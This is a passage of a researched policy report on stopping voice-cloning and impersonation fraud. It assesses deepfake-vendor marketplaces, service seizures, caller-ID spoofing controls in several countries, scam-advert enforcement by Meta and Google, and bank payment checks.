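Briefly's *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams* gives an estimate by Elliptic, a company that sells cryptocurrency tracing. Elliptic found at least $3.9 million in payments to four wallets it linked to Haotian, almost half with ties to a scam marketplace under US sanctions. Outsiders can't easily check how Elliptic decided who owned each wallet, and Haotian's revenue could be higher if it has other wallets. Readers also can't tell from revenue how many frauds used the software or whether those frauds would have failed without it.

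Card networks have no control over these payments. Removing the software would also achieve little, because Haotian probably built it from open-source tools, according to 404 Media's investigation. beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* quotes the finding that the product's real value is its technical support. If so, shutting down Haotian would mainly hurt offenders who can't set up the tools themselves.

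Vendors like Haotian find customers through marketplaces on Telegram, which also offer money laundering and malware. Haotian was one of thousands of merchants on one such marketplace, Huione Guarantee, according to Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*. American authorities have since cut Huione's parent group off from the US financial system, and researchers estimate that a competitor, Xinbi Guarantee, has handled up to $21 billion, as ChongLuaDao, a Vietnamese anti-scam organisation, reports. That total covers every kind of transaction, and Haotian's known revenue is equivalent to about 0.02% of it, so a marketplace of that size hardly depends on deepfake software sales.

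Telegram removed many of Huione's and Xinbi's channels in May 2025, but sellers moved to other marketplaces, including Tudou Guarantee, or opened new channels. Haotian evidently kept operating, since 404 Media tested its software the following year. Targeting these marketplaces may do more to disrupt money laundering, which scam centres need every day, than to stop sales of software that a buyer needs to purchase only once.

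### What happens after the police seize a service

Police have closed several services that could support voice-cloning fraud, including iSpoof in November 2022 and LabHost in April 2024. iSpoof let callers display a false number, and LabHost sold ready-made phishing websites. Police mostly reported how many users and victims the services had, not what the users did after the closures.

DDoS attacks are easier to follow because researchers run decoy servers that record them. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two rounds of seizures by American, British and Dutch police. They combined records from decoys with a security company's attack alerts, the services' own published totals and visits to the seized websites:

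| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11, including 9 for the second time |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Change in attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear change |

Some operators had prepared for seizures. After an earlier round in December 2018, one service was back within three days on a domain its operators had registered that June, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019).

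Almost half of the services seized in December 2022 never came back, and one operator advertised his source code for sale. The replacement sites for the others attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals. But attacks recovered, perhaps because customers found newer services or other methods. Two large services that accounted for more than half of the attacks such services reported survived both rounds of seizures.

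A 30% fall that lasts six weeks prevents only about 3.5% of a year's attacks. The true effect may be smaller, because the first seizures took place on 14 December and attacks often decline around Christmas. The researchers adjusted for the season but still regard the measured fall as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures.

Seizing a voice tool might have a shorter effect if the software runs on customers' own computers, since copies could keep working after the seller's website disappears. The effect would last longer if the software needed the seller's server to generate speech or check a licence. Police could make a seizure more useful by timing it just before an expected rise in fraud, or by taking customer records that identify offenders.

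Warnings to potential customers cost far less than seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts to warn people in the UK who looked for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues cite earlier research that found attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The difference disappeared soon after the adverts ended. Many users of DDoS services wrongly believe they are legal, and police think most users are minors, so they can learn something from a warning. Someone searching for a way to fake the voice of a victim's relative to demand a ransom already knows it is a crime, but an advert might still persuade them that the police are watching.

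## Blocking and authenticating phone calls

A fraudster with a cloned voice still has to reach the victim. Phone companies can check where a call entered their network and whether the caller has the right to use the number shown on the victim's screen. These checks work the same way whether or not the voice is cloned.

### How a foreign call shows a local number

*Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a statement by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that a call carries two numbers. Phone companies use the network number to identify where the call came from, while the presentation number appears on the recipient's screen. The two can differ for legitimate reasons, such as when a call centre displays the number of the business it works for. Fraudsters use this to display a number that isn't theirs, which is known as spoofing.

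A spoofed call from abroad typically travels like this:

1. The fraudster uses an internet call provider and chooses a number to display. Some services, such as iSpoof before police seized it, sold false numbers to anyone who paid.
2. The provider hands the call to one or more intermediary carriers.
3. A gateway provider, the first company in the victim's country to handle the call, brings it into the national network. It often has no dealings with the caller and no way to check the number.
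4. The victim's phone company delivers the call. If the false number matches a saved contact, the phone may show that contact's name.

The number displayed affects whether people answer. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24% of phone users said they were likely to pick up a call from a UK mobile number they didn't recognise. The figure was 17% for a withheld number and 8% for an unfamiliar foreign number.

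Calls made inside apps such as WhatsApp don't take this route, so none of the checks on phone numbers apply to them.

### What a signed caller ID proves

The United States requires phone companies to sign caller information with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which the largest companies had to adopt by June 2021. It works in four steps:

1. The caller's phone company decides how much it knows about the caller and the number.
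2. It creates a short record with the two phone numbers, the time and a grade from A to C, and signs the record with a secret key.
3. The signed record travels with the call.
4. The recipient's phone company uses a public certificate to check who signed the record and that nobody has altered it. It can then show the recipient a tick or a warning, or use the result to help decide whether to block the call.

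| Grade | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use this number |
| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network |

Even an A grade covers only the number, not the voice or the purpose of the call, so a fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can get an A grade and then play a cloned voice. The grade is also only as reliable as the company that awards it, as Lingo showed when it falsely labelled the New Hampshire robocall.

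*CallShield* lists further gaps. Older parts of the telephone network can't carry the signature, the certificates don't extend to most other countries, and recipients don't see the grade. The paper cites research in which 25% of calls graded B and 33% of calls graded C were robocalls. Since most C calls were not robocalls, a phone company that blocked every C call would cut off many legitimate callers.

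### Countries that block foreign calls with domestic numbers

Several countries have taken a simpler approach, which is to check whether a call's origin matches the number it shows. A call from abroad that shows a domestic landline number is nearly always suspicious. Mobile numbers are harder to judge, because people travel with their phones and call home.

| Country | Treatment of foreign calls that show a domestic number | Start |
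|---|---|---|
| Finland | Blocked, unless a mobile customer is really abroad | July 2022 for landline numbers, October 2023 for mobile |
| UK | Landline numbers generally blocked; unverified mobile numbers to be hidden | January 2025 for the latest landline guidance, July 2027 for mobile |
| Ireland | Landline and mobile numbers blocked | Compulsory from October 2024 |
| Singapore | Landline and mobile numbers blocked | December 2022 |
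| Australia | Phone companies must trace and block scam calls, including spoofed ones | December 2020 |

#### Finland

Elisa, the largest Finnish phone company, began blocking spoofed calls from abroad in 2021, after finding that about 75% of the foreign calls reaching Finnish numbers that July were spoofed, according to Elisa and Traficom's *Scam call and payment fraud prevention*. Traficom, the Finnish regulator, then made blocking compulsory for every phone company. To let travellers' calls through, the companies use a shared service that tells them whether a mobile customer is currently abroad. Traficom (2024) stresses that offenders could still have used any single company that lacked the filter. Offenders can similarly choose the cloning service with the weakest safeguards, but phone companies are easier to regulate because a national regulator can reach every one in its country.

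Finns lost about €7.1 million to callers posing as technical support in 2020 and 2021, or almost €1.8 million per half-year, but less than €600 in the second half of 2022. Traficom's *Obligations of the Regulation come into effect* (2023) reports that the mobile rule stopped more than 200,000 calls on some days after it took effect in October 2023, and that about 60% of foreign calls showing Finnish mobile numbers were fake in the first two weeks.

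Elisa and Traficom put losses for the whole of 2022 at under €3,000, which would mean that losses had already collapsed in the first half of the year, before the landline rule applied. Elisa's voluntary blocking could explain much of this, although the company has only about 40% of the market. The offenders may also have given up on Finland for other reasons. There is no comparison group, and the account comes from a crime prevention award application by the regulator and a company that sells the blocking system abroad. Even so, a fall of more than 99% is hard to attribute to chance or changes in reporting.

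Total fraud did not fall. Finance Finland's *Volume of fraud skyrockets in Finland* reports that attempted digital fraud rose by 39% in 2024 to €107.2 million. Finance Finland's *Total value of attempted digital fraud climbed to €148 million* reports that victims lost €72.5 million of the €148 million attempted in 2025. Callers who posed as bank staff and persuaded customers to move money to a "safe account" took €38.4 million, of which banks stopped or recovered €23.8 million. The remaining €14.6 million is about twice what fake technical support cost Finns in 2020 and 2021 combined.

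Finland seems to have eliminated one method of phone fraud while others grew. Nobody has shown that the same offenders switched from one to another, but they had ways to keep calling. Traficom warned in 2023 that scammers could withhold their numbers or use foreign numbers that resemble those of Finnish authorities. Elisa's *Finnish call blocking solution reveals phone scammers' playbook* describes automated callers that try the same customer from several countries' numbers in quick succession.

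#### The United Kingdom

BT, a large British phone company, stopped up to a million calls a day in the first month after it began blocking calls from abroad that showed UK landline numbers. Since the latest landline guidance took effect, phone companies have told Ofcom that offenders may be spoofing mobile numbers instead. Ofcom's data fit that explanation, because mobile networks received about six times as many calls from abroad showing UK mobile numbers as they could identify as genuine. Some of the unidentified calls came from legitimate internet services that use mobile numbers, so the ratio doesn't measure spoofing exactly.

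From 15 July 2027, the first British company to handle such a call should hide the number unless the call arrived by a route that verifies it. Most 4G and 5G calls from travellers pass this test because they go through the customer's own network in the UK. Ofcom decided not to block the rest because some travellers still depend on older networks. It also rejected a Finnish-style roaming check as too costly and complex for the UK.

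This is a weaker measure than Finland's. In Ofcom's survey, hiding the number reduces the share of people likely to answer from 24% to 17%, a fall of less than a third. A hidden number would also help an offender more than displaying their real foreign number. Genuine calls from old networks abroad, perhaps from a daughter in real trouble, will also appear with the number withheld.

Loss figures don't clearly show that the landline rules have helped. Calls and texts accounted for 31% of the money lost to authorised payment fraud in 2023 and 28% in 2025. The amount rose from £107 million to about £160 million, but the later data cover many more financial firms. Ofcom estimates that scam calls cost people in the UK around £200 million a year, including fraud in which the victim didn't make the payment. BT objected during the consultation that there was no definitive evidence on how much of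 the harm came from spoofed mobile numbers.

#### Ireland

The Irish regulator, ComReg, learned about roaming checks from Finland and Singapore, according to its *Nuisance Communication Update* (2025). By spring 2026, Irish phone companies had blocked 125 million calls under rules that became compulsory in October 2024. McBride (2026), in *Nuisance Communications Interventions in Ireland*, attributes 74% of these to the check on mobile numbers and 21% to the check on landline numbers. A list of business numbers that should never make outgoing calls accounted for only about 11,000 of the blocked calls.

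Research for ComReg in 2022 estimated the harm from scam calls and texts at €309 million. ComReg's *Nuisance Communications Scam Call Interventions Update* (2025) reports the number of blocked calls but gives no later figure for losses, saying only that fewer calls "should" mean less financial harm. In a banking industry survey from September 2026, 85% of Irish consumers still encountered suspicious calls, texts, emails or online content every month (Kitson, 2026, *Consumers increasingly targeted by suspicious calls, texts and e-mails*). The survey combines all these channels, so calls could have become rarer without changing the result.

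Scammers have tried at least one way around the rules. The Irish Times' *Scam calls from UK +44 numbers in Ireland* (2025) reports that scam calls appearing to come from the UK surged in late 2025. ComReg's spokesman thought the likely reason was the approach of Christmas, when people expect calls from relatives abroad, but he also said scammers look for new routes when old ones close. In 2026 Ireland added a "voice firewall", which checks call traffic for unusual patterns and can also catch spoofed foreign numbers.

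#### Singapore

Singapore has the clearest evidence that blocking deters spoofing. In the first nine months of 2022, around 700 million foreign calls arrived with Singapore's +65 prefix. A year later, after blocking had begun, the number was 18 million, according to IMDA, the country's telecommunications regulator. Phone companies blocked 12 million of those as spoofed. Most of the fall therefore came from callers who stopped trying, and counting only blocked calls would not have shown it.

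Scams overall went the other way for two years. The figures come from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026):

| First half of | Scam cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before blocking | 13,576 | S$342 million |
| 2023 | 22,853 | S$309 million |
| 2024 | 26,563 | S$522 million |
| 2025 | 19,644 | S$500 million |
| 2026 | 16,821 | S$411 million |

Singapore's communications ministry told parliament that some offenders had begun to buy local SIM cards illegally (MCI, 2024). Calls from these cards show a real Singaporean number, so a filter for spoofed numbers does not block them. The government made it a crime to let others misuse a SIM card registered in one's name and limited most subscribers to ten cards.

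Scams that began with a phone call rose from 2,763 in the first half of 2024 to 3,204 a year later, while total cases fell, according to ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025). In the first half of 2026, only 9.7% of cases, or about 1,630, began with a phone call, compared with 27.6% on messaging platforms. The SIM limit may have contributed to this drop, but so may many other factors. The police also cut off 47,500 mobile lines in those six months, and the government ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation.

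People in Singapore can also ask their phone company to block all international calls. This stops every foreign caller who uses the phone network, including relatives and businesses abroad.

#### Australia

Australia's industry code covers scam calls in general, and phone companies had blocked more than two billion of them by late 2024. Reported scam losses still rose to A$3.1 billion in 2022, two years after the code began, before falling to about A$2 billion in 2024. The fall came after a National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July 2023 and brought banks, phone companies and online platforms together, so it can't be attributed to call blocking alone.

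### American rules on AI voices and phone companies

In February 2024, 18 days after the New Hampshire robocall, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 law on robocalls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling gives regulators and recipients a firmer basis for suing a company that sends bulk messages in cloned voices. It adds little against someone who fakes a kidnapping, because that was already a crime.

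The duties of phone companies may matter more. Each must take steps to know its customers and stop them from making illegal calls, and must describe those steps in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. Other companies must refuse calls sent directly by an unlisted provider, so removal can put a provider out of business. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 providers at once. Many had failed to correct faulty filings, which doesn't show that they carried fraudulent calls. An owner who loses one listing might also register a new company.

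Providers have had to renew their entries every year since 2026, and the FCC can fine them $10,000 for false information. In October 2025, the FCC proposed marking calls from abroad as foreign and asked whether to ban them from showing American numbers. Such a ban would bring the United States closer to Finland's approach.

The data are mixed on whether these measures have reduced fraud. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. However, the call-blocking company YouMail estimated that there were about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, many of them legal. Losses reported to the FTC from frauds that began with a phone call rose from about $700 million to almost $950 million over the same years. People may be complaining less because their phones silence more calls, while the calls that get through may cost victims more.

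### Warnings before and during the call

A phone company or handset can warn the recipient instead of blocking the call. Three Ireland's *Voice Firewall* blocks calls it rates as high risk and replaces the number with "Possible Scam" on those it rates as medium risk. In Britain, O2 introduced free AI-based scam call protection in October 2026 after a trial that autumn (Jackson, 2026, *O2 UK deploys free AI-powered scam call protection for all customers*).

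iPhones can automatically answer unknown callers and ask for their name and reason for calling. The owner sees the reply and decides whether to pick up. This probably deters callers who work through long lists of numbers. It would do less against someone with a cloned voice and a prepared script, who could give a plausible reason such as "It's me, I've had an accident."

Other tools monitor the conversation itself. Google's Scam Detection for Pixel phones analyses calls on the device and alerts the user to patterns typical of fraud, such as a demand for gift cards. The South Korean carrier KT reported 91.6% accuracy for its own warnings in the first half of 2025. That figure does not include the false-alarm rate, which matters as much here as it does for synthetic-speech detectors. A later version of KT's system also checks for synthetic speech and the voices of known offenders.

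Unlike synthetic-speech detectors, tools that analyze what a caller says can also flag scams by human actors, who still have to ask for money. But the warning reaches someone who may already be frightened, and the caller can tell them to ignore it.

### Proving that a caller is genuine

The alternative is to give genuine callers something that an impostor lacks. The research design *CallShield* does this by hiding a secret handshake in its watermark:

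1. Two relatives, or a bank and its customer, store the same secret key on their phones in advance.
2. During a call, the phones exchange four short messages hidden in the speech, including a challenge that changes every time.
3. The caller's phone combines the challenge with the key to compute a response.
4. The other phone does the same computation and accepts the caller if the results match. A recording of an earlier call fails because the challenge is new.

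In its designers' tests, the handshake succeeded 99.2% of the time with clean audio and over 95% with common kinds of distortion, and it never accepted a caller without the key. It needs no internet connection or help from the phone company. However, the watermark carries only 25 bits per second, so the process takes 63 seconds on average, which is a long wait for someone who thinks they hear their child crying. The key also identifies the phone rather than the person, so a thief with an unlocked phone and a clone of its owner's voice could pass.

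Singapore's large banks already use a simpler method, sending a notification through their app when they call a customer so that the customer can check that the call is real. The police also plan to test a single recognisable prefix for their own calls. These measures suit institutions better than families, because institutions can tell all their customers what to expect.

### Stopping clones and human impostors alike

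A check on the phone number doesn't depend on the voice, so offenders can't get round it by hiring an actor, as they can with a control on cloning tools. The Finnish results are encouraging because losses from fake technical support calls, which need no familiar voice, collapsed without any analysis of callers' voices.

However, a caller with a convincing voice clone may have less need to spoof a number. Displaying the bank's number makes a caller who claims to be a bank employee much more believable, but a caller who sounds like the victim's daughter can explain an unfamiliar number by saying she lost her phone. Number checks should therefore work best against impersonation of banks, officials and companies, and less well against family emergency frauds, unless the offender has spoofed a relative's number.

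Call blocking also cannot stop fraud that bypasses the phone network. In the UK, a perfect block on fraudulent calls and texts would have prevented at most 28% of authorised payment fraud losses in 2025. The share may be higher for voice cloning fraud, since the victim has to hear the voice, but the Fideuram theft began on WhatsApp.

An invented example illustrates how much number checks could still help. Suppose that 20% of voice cloning fraud relies on spoofed numbers, a filter blocks 90% of those calls, and offenders complete half of the blocked frauds another way. The filter then prevents 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 9%, of voice cloning fraud. If human impostors commit ten times as much fraud and the same percentages apply to them, the filter prevents ten times as much of their fraud, so a regulator who counted only voice cloning fraud would see less than a tenth of the benefit.

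## Removing fraudulent adverts and accounts from online platforms

Fraudsters can bypass the phone network by buying an advert featuring a cloned celebrity or financial expert, or by opening a messaging account in the name of someone the victim trusts, as in the Fideuram theft.

Adverts that use cloned voices may well cost victims more than family distress calls do. Of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, $632 million came from investment fraud and at most about $5 million from distress calls. If only a twentieth of the investment losses began with a cloned voice in an advert, that share would still be about six times the losses from distress calls.

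### From an advert to a private chat

A fraudulent advert is usually only the first step in a scam. Fortune (2025) describes a scheme in which Instagram adverts used AI-generated videos of Abby Joseph Cohen, an investment strategist associated with Goldman Sachs, to lead people to fraudulent WhatsApp groups. Another scheme used the name and image of Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America. According to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, people in its WhatsApp group coached victims to buy shares in a small Chinese company, then allegedly sold their own as the price rose. Investors say they lost more than $300 million. Because they bought real shares, their banks may not have seen any transfers to suspicious accounts.

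Advertising costs fraudsters little. Which?, a British consumer group, cites an investment scam whose operators spent just over £21,000 in a month on more than 250 adverts featuring deepfakes of Prime Minister Keir Starmer. That is about £84 per advert, so the money taken from one victim could pay for many of them.

### Four ways to stop an advert

| Measure | What it can stop | How offenders get round it |
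|---|---|---|
| Removal after a report | Further views of one advert | They post another |
| Advertiser identity verification | Anonymous buyers, and banned ones who return | They use forged documents or rented accounts |
| Face or voice matching | Adverts that copy a known public figure | They copy someone less famous, or invent an expert |
| Suspension of a whole network | Many adverts and accounts at once | They open accounts that the platform doesn't connect to the old ones |

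Removing fraud after a report depends on someone recognising it and the platform accepting their report. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces Reuters articles based on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. When Singapore's police later sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff decided that only 23% broke the company's rules.

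A law can force platforms to respond faster. Taiwan requires them to remove a fraudulent advert within 24 hours of an official notice, with fines of up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000), according to Taipei Times (2024). Officials review the public's reports before they notify a platform. In *United Against Fraud* (2026), Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that reviewers had confirmed only 542,082 of 1.1 million reports as fraudulent. Without this review, a platform that removed every reported item could take down a lot of legitimate content.

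Face matching compares the people in an advert with pictures of public figures. Public figures also appear in genuine adverts, so the platform needs evidence beyond a match, such as a new account or a link to a fake website. Meta (2026) says its AI systems now combine text, images and context to find impersonators, but gives no catch rate or error rate. Voice matching, which ElevenLabs already uses for its no-go voices, could help when a clip shows no face.

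### Google's 90% fall in reports

In March 2024, Google banned adverts that impersonate a public figure, or falsely imply an endorsement, to get money or information from users, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Google states in its *Ads Safety Report* for 2024 that it assigned more than 100 experts to the problem and permanently suspended over 700,000 advertiser accounts, and that reports of this kind of advert then fell by 90%.

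Google counted reports of adverts rather than the adverts themselves, their victims or the money lost. It doesn't give the starting number, the months it compared or who made the reports. People usually report an advert only when they recognise it as fraudulent, so reports would fall if the clones became more convincing during the year, even if the number of adverts stayed the same. Reports would also fall if the advertisers moved to Facebook. The suspensions probably removed many of the adverts from Google, since a change in users' habits could hardly explain a 90% drop by itself, but how much fraud they prevented is unknown.

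Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* doesn't update the figure for impersonation adverts. Its broader counts moved in different directions:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts blocked or removed under scam-related policies | 415 million | 602 million |
| Accounts suspended for scams | Over 5 million | Over 4 million |
| All advertiser accounts suspended | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |

Google may have become better at stopping adverts without suspending the advertiser, or fraudsters may have placed more adverts from each account. Google also reports 80% fewer mistaken suspensions, but doesn't say how many still occur.

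Meta also cites as evidence a 58% fall in user reports of scam adverts over 18 months, a figure it gave Reuters in November 2025. Users whose earlier reports led to no action may have stopped reporting.

### How much fraud Meta tolerated

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, Reuters reported. About $7 billion a year came from scam adverts with clear signs of fraud, which Meta showed to users an estimated 15 billion times a day. The estimates cover every kind of scam, whether or not it used AI, and the $16 billion also includes illegal gambling and banned medical products. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company had later found a lower figure, which he declined to give.

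Meta's automated systems banned an advertiser only if they calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud. Below that threshold, Meta charged likely fraudsters more to win an advertising auction. Stone said that tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Small advertisers could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked them, and some large advertisers could be flagged more than 500 times.

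A high threshold for bans protects honest businesses. Suppose Meta's systems accurately rate 1,000 advertisers as 85% likely to be fraudulent. Banning them all would stop 850 fraudsters and shut out 150 honest companies. Meta could also have paused their adverts until they proved who they were, which would have delayed the honest companies but hindered the fraudsters much more.

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, according to a document that Reuters saw. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

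The best evidence that enforcement works comes from Meta's business in China, where companies can advertise to foreigners although Chinese citizens can't use the platforms. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned adverts from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. A general trend can't easily explain both the fall and the later rise, although the figures are shares of revenue and don't measure victims' losses.

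The same Chinese business shows why suspending individual accounts may achieve little. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had placed $28 million of banned adverts in the previous month. They proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of that total, and expected the advertisers to switch to accounts that remained open.

### Mandatory verification in Taiwan and Singapore

Identity checks could make it harder for banned advertisers to return. Meta let advertisers open an account with little more than an email address or phone number, so banned ones could sign up again. In 2022, its staff found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta resisted verifying all advertisers, according to a Reuters article republished by Carrier Management (2025). It estimated that verification would cost $2 billion, and that turning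 away unverified advertisers could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

Taiwan made verification compulsory, first for financial adverts and then for all adverts. Its regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert, and Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%.

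The Taiwanese government's figures are much more dramatic. It has scanned online adverts since December 2023, and compares the worst week of 2024 with the average week in June 2026:

| Adverts detected per week | Peak in 2024 | June 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk financial and investment adverts | 77,484 | 388 | 99% |
| Adverts that impersonate someone | 38,139 | 670 | 98% |

Meta's 29% is a better estimate of the effect of verification alone. The government's comparison starts from the worst week and also includes the effects of faster removal, public reporting and the government's own scanning. Adverts written to avoid the scanner's patterns would also drop out of the count.

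Platforms can influence such counts too. When Japan was considering mandatory verification, Meta's staff repeatedly ran Japanese regulators' searches for scam adverts and deleted the results, so regulators saw a cleaner platform than ordinary users did. Meta added the tactic to its plan for dealing with regulators in other countries, though Reuters does not report that it distorted Taiwan's figures. Stone replied that users benefited because Meta also removed these adverts from its platforms.

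Losses are a more useful test. In August 2024, losses to fake investments were NT$8.9 billion, or about 64% of all reported fraud losses, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange. In October 2025 they were 72% lower, at NT$2.5 billion, according to police figures in the Taipei Times (2025). Losses to all other fraud fell by only about 30%, from roughly NT$5 billion to NT$3.5 billion. The difference suggests that measures aimed at investment fraud, including the advertising rules, had an effect.

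This is still a rough comparison of only two months. The October figure for other fraud includes NT$1.1 billion lost to fake romances that led to fake investments, so the police may have changed how they classify some cases. But Taiwan's improvement has lasted. The news site Newtalk reported in June 2026 that there were 40% fewer fraud cases in May than in August 2024.

Some of the harm moved abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser from reaching people in Taiwan, its software showed the adverts more often in the advertiser's other target countries. "This would go for harm as well," staff wrote in March 2025. If Taiwan blocked 29 of every 100 views of scam adverts and Meta's software moved 20 of them to other countries, Taiwan's regulator would see a 29% drop, but total views worldwide would fall by only nine. Meta's software causes this displacement without any action by the fraudster,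 so a platform could stop it by applying a ban in every country.

Nobody appears to have measured how many advertisers moved to other platforms within Taiwan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that the messaging app LINE acted against 142,006 accounts involved in fraud between November 2024 and July 2026, but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Singapore also requires advertiser verification. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) reports scam losses of S$913 million in 2025, about 18% less than in 2024. Singapore was also restricting SIM cards and tightening other rules at the time, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to advertiser checks.

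A Reuters reporter showed how verification can work, and how advertisers avoid it elsewhere. In November 2025 he rented advertising accounts through resellers for $30 or less each, after telling the resellers he intended to break Meta's rules. His adverts promised a 10% weekly return and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Meta's system blocked him from advertising in Taiwan and Singapore. A determined group might get further, since consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers used AI to forge documents for identity checks.

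Outside those markets, Meta plans for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. The remaining 10% would be worth about $20 billion a year and could include many scam adverts. Meta says this money will come from low-risk businesses, such as local ice cream shops, but whether that is true depends on how well Meta can recognise fraudsters posing as these businesses. Google says that more than 90% of the adverts people see on its services already come from verified advertisers.

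### Pressure from regulators and courts

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk from scam adverts, including AI-generated ones that impersonate public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to the 159 million scam adverts it had removed in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

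If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion. A fine that large could change the company's incentives. In 2024, Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, less than the $7 billion a year they thought the riskiest scam adverts brought in.

American courts are considering whether Section 230's legal shield for websites also covers adverts that a platform helps to write. Investors in the scheme that used Subramanian's name argue that Meta's AI tools generated and tested the adverts' text and images. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal judge allowed their claims to proceed in 2026. Another judge had allowed claims to proceed in a 2024 ruling on fake adverts featuring the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest. Neither judge has decided that Meta is liable. Eric Goldman, a law professor who studies Section 230, told American Banker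 that both rulings are outliers.

Local governments are suing as well. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026 for penalties and repayment of victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026).

### Impersonators on encrypted messaging services

A platform can inspect every advert before publishing it, but it cannot do the same with private messages like those used to impersonate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. In June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left at least two of them voicemails in an AI-generated imitation of Rubio's voice, according to a State Department cable that the Washington Post reported in July.

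Signal could not have listened to the voicemails because it uses end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read or play a message. It also encrypts display names, so its staff could not have searched for new accounts called Rubio. The company knows little more than an account's phone number, when the user registered it and when it last connected. It can block an account after recipients report it, but the offender can register another number.

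Unusual message volume can expose an account that contacts thousands of strangers, but it would not have helped here either, because the cable lists only five targets. The app can warn a recipient that a message comes from someone new. That might prompt a foreign minister to ring the State Department, but an impersonator can easily explain a new number.

Other services have more information to act on, especially if the user cooperates. Meta's Messenger warns some users when a chat with a new contact resembles a known scam, and offers an AI review of recent messages if they agree to share them. When a fraudulent advert on Meta's platforms leads to a WhatsApp group, Meta hosts both, so it could investigate the group when it removes the advert, even without reading the messages.

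Fraudsters sometimes take over a real account instead of creating a fake one. In 2024 a hacker used the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force to promote a cryptocurrency scam, and one former colleague lost C$40,000. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline, by which time at least four other colleagues had lost money. The scam apparently didn't need a cloned voice, but a cloned voice message could have reassured a friend who had doubts. WhatsApp now warns users about suspicious attempts to link their account to another device, a common way to take over an account. A warning that prevents a takeover also protects the user's contacts, whatever the fraudster planned to send them.

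## Stopping and recovering the victim's transfer

A fraudster who gets past the phone company or online platform still has no money until the victim sends some. The payment then usually goes through a bank and at least one receiving account before it becomes cash or cryptocurrency.

| Step | Controls | How offenders respond |
|---|---|---|
| The victim decides to pay | Calling back on a known number, a code word, a second person's approval | They demand secrecy and keep the victim on the line |
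| The bank processes the payment | Payee name checks, warnings, delays, limits | They coach the victim to ignore warnings and lie about the purpose |
| An account receives the money | Monitoring for money mules (people whose accounts move stolen funds), freezes | They use new accounts and move the money on quickly |
| The money leaves as cash or cryptocurrency | Withdrawal limits, checks by exchanges, court orders | They convert it before anyone reports the fraud |

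### Checking with the real person

The simplest control is to hang up and call the supposed caller on a number the victim already had. This works no matter how good the clone is, because the call reaches the real daughter or executive. Benda (2026), in *Testimony of Paul Benda*, recommended this kind of independent check to the US Senate on behalf of the American Bankers Association. He also said that offenders prevent it by having a second caller, posing as a lawyer or police officer, tell the victim not to contact other relatives. During the supposed kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, the caller kept Del Mastro occupied for five hours while her daughter was at work.

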